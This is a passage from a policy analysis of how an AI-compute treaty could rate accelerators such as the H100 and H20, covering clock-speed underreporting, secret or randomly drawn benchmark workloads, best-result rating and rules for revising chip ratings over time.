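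Peak throughput is less solid than it looks. Lockwood, in *peak FLOPS*, calls its calculation "a bit contrived" because of the complex thermal conditions in which processors work. He derives the H100's figure from its 528 matrix units, each of which can do 1,024 operations per clock cycle:

528 × 1,024 × 1.83 billion cycles per second = 989 trillion operations per second

At 1.4 billion cycles per second, the same chip would rate 757, or 23 per cent lower. A company in a capped country could therefore list a low clock speed and let customers raise it after delivery. Inspectors would need to measure the fastest speed the chip can sustain and find out whether its owner can unlock a higher one.

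Specifications also describe ideal conditions, which is the main reservation about datasheet figures in *Transformative AI and Compute*, an older survey of such measures. For example, Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that delays and memory limits make hundreds of small chips far less useful than their combined arithmetic performance suggests. Adding up TPP would overrate such a collection and underrate a warehouse of H20s.

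The parties could add memory bandwidth, capacity and link speed to the formula, but they would then have to decide how much each one counts, which is the same choice as weighting workloads. MIRI avoids this choice with a rule that a group of chips needs monitoring if either its arithmetic or its memory passes the limit. This works for deciding whom to inspect, where a mistake leads only to an unnecessary visit. The rule would be harsh as a national cap. State B's memory equals that of 480,000 H100s, so its total would be eight times the figure based on arithmetic.

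### Keeping the workloads secret

Artificial Analysis keeps its agent sessions secret to guard against tuning, and the AI Futures Project wants any official measure of AI capability to include private benchmarks for the same reason. A treaty's technical body could write workloads that neither state sees before the test.

Keeping the reference workloads secret protects against software that raises a score on known tests. It does little against a state that wants its chips to score low, because lowering the clock speed slows every workload, secret or not. But secrecy would catch chip software that recognises the official test and slows down only for that, because an inspector would run a disguised near-copy and find that the chip ran faster.

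The two states could publish a pool of workloads and draw a few at random on the day of the test, using random numbers from both sides. Neither would trust a secret list that the other might have influenced or stolen. If the pool has 40 workloads and a vendor has tuned for 10 of them, a draw of four has about a 0.2 per cent chance of containing only tuned workloads.

A simple lottery would be unfair in another way. If half the pool is compute-bound and half memory-bound, all four workloads will be of the same kind in about one draw in ten. State B would then count as 60,000 or 478,000 by chance. To prevent this, the parties would have to agree in advance how many workloads to draw from each kind. Random selection can therefore protect the choice of individual tests, but the parties still have to negotiate the weights.

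### Rating by the best result

Averaging results guards against lucky runs when entrants want high scores, but it rewards slow entries when they want low ones. Suppose that State B submits nine H20 results at 320 tokens per second and State A submits one at 703. The average is 358. One verified run at 703 proves that the chip can reach that speed, whoever tuned the software, so the rating could use the best verified result instead. It would then be 703, and State B would gain nothing from its slow runs.

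State A would now want to exaggerate the speed of State B's chips. MLPerf's existing checks would be useful again, since they are designed to catch this kind of cheating. State A's engineers would have to hand over their code and repeat the result, at the required accuracy, on a machine that State B had inspected.

Measured speed also varies by chance. If the standard deviation between runs is 5 per cent, the fastest of ten will on average be nearly 8 per cent above the mean. The fairest rule is probably to take the median of several runs for each version of the software, and rate the accelerator on the best median. The delay limits must be the same for everyone, because they can change a rating several-fold.

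A harder problem is that the best known result depends on how many people have tried to improve it. Engineers all over the world tune code for Nvidia's chips. A chip that only one country uses will have fewer results, so its rating will lag further behind what it can do. A treaty with this rule would therefore also need to give rival engineers the right to work on the chip.

The parties must also decide whether to keep updating the reference chip's result. If the H100's best result rises along with the other chips' results, ratings continue to measure relative speed. If the parties freeze the H100's result on the day of signing, better software raises every rating, so each state is allowed fewer chips every year. Some parties might want that, since better software makes the same chips more powerful, but they should choose it deliberately.

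### Agreeing on the rule before its effects are known

State B objects to the geometric mean because it already owns 400,000 H20s. If the parties had agreed on a revision rule before either knew which chips it would hold, both would have had reason to pick an accurate one. That is a reason to settle the rule at signing, including the formula, the dates and the data source, and to let the technical body apply it without another vote.

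It would be hard to keep the two sides ignorant of which update rules would favour them. Export controls have already given China a different mix of chips from that of the United States, and each government knows roughly what its factories can make. But neither can easily predict how AI work will change. Long contexts have favoured memory bandwidth, for example, while speculative decoding favours peak throughput. A rule that updates the workloads to follow usage would therefore be a gamble for both sides, which might make it acceptable, although a state that loses heavily could still withdraw.

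The rule could soften the losses by limiting how much a rating may change each year. With a limit of 10 per cent, the H20's rating would take eleven years to rise from 0.15 to 0.42, its geometric mean, and few H20s would be left by then. With a limit of 25 per cent, it would take five years.

Adjusting the caps instead could let a state expand its training capacity. Suppose that State B's cap is 60,000, exactly what it holds, and the parties raise the cap to 169,000 when the new ratings take effect. Nothing changes on the first day, but State B can then scrap its H20s and buy 169,000 H100s, which would nearly triple its training capacity within the rules.

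Attaching the old rating to individual chips would be safer. State B's existing H20s would still count as 60,000 until it retired them, and any chip it acquired later would count at the new rate. The MIRI draft already requires a register of chips in large clusters, with serial numbers where available and an update at least every 90 days, so inspectors could tell old chips from new. The undercount would last only as long as the chips, whose lifespan Scher and colleagues put at a few years. But State B would have an incentive to buy more H20s as soon as it saw the revision coming. Three Chinese firms together once ordered 1.3 million, so the cut-off would have to be the day someone proposes the revision rather than the day it takes effect.
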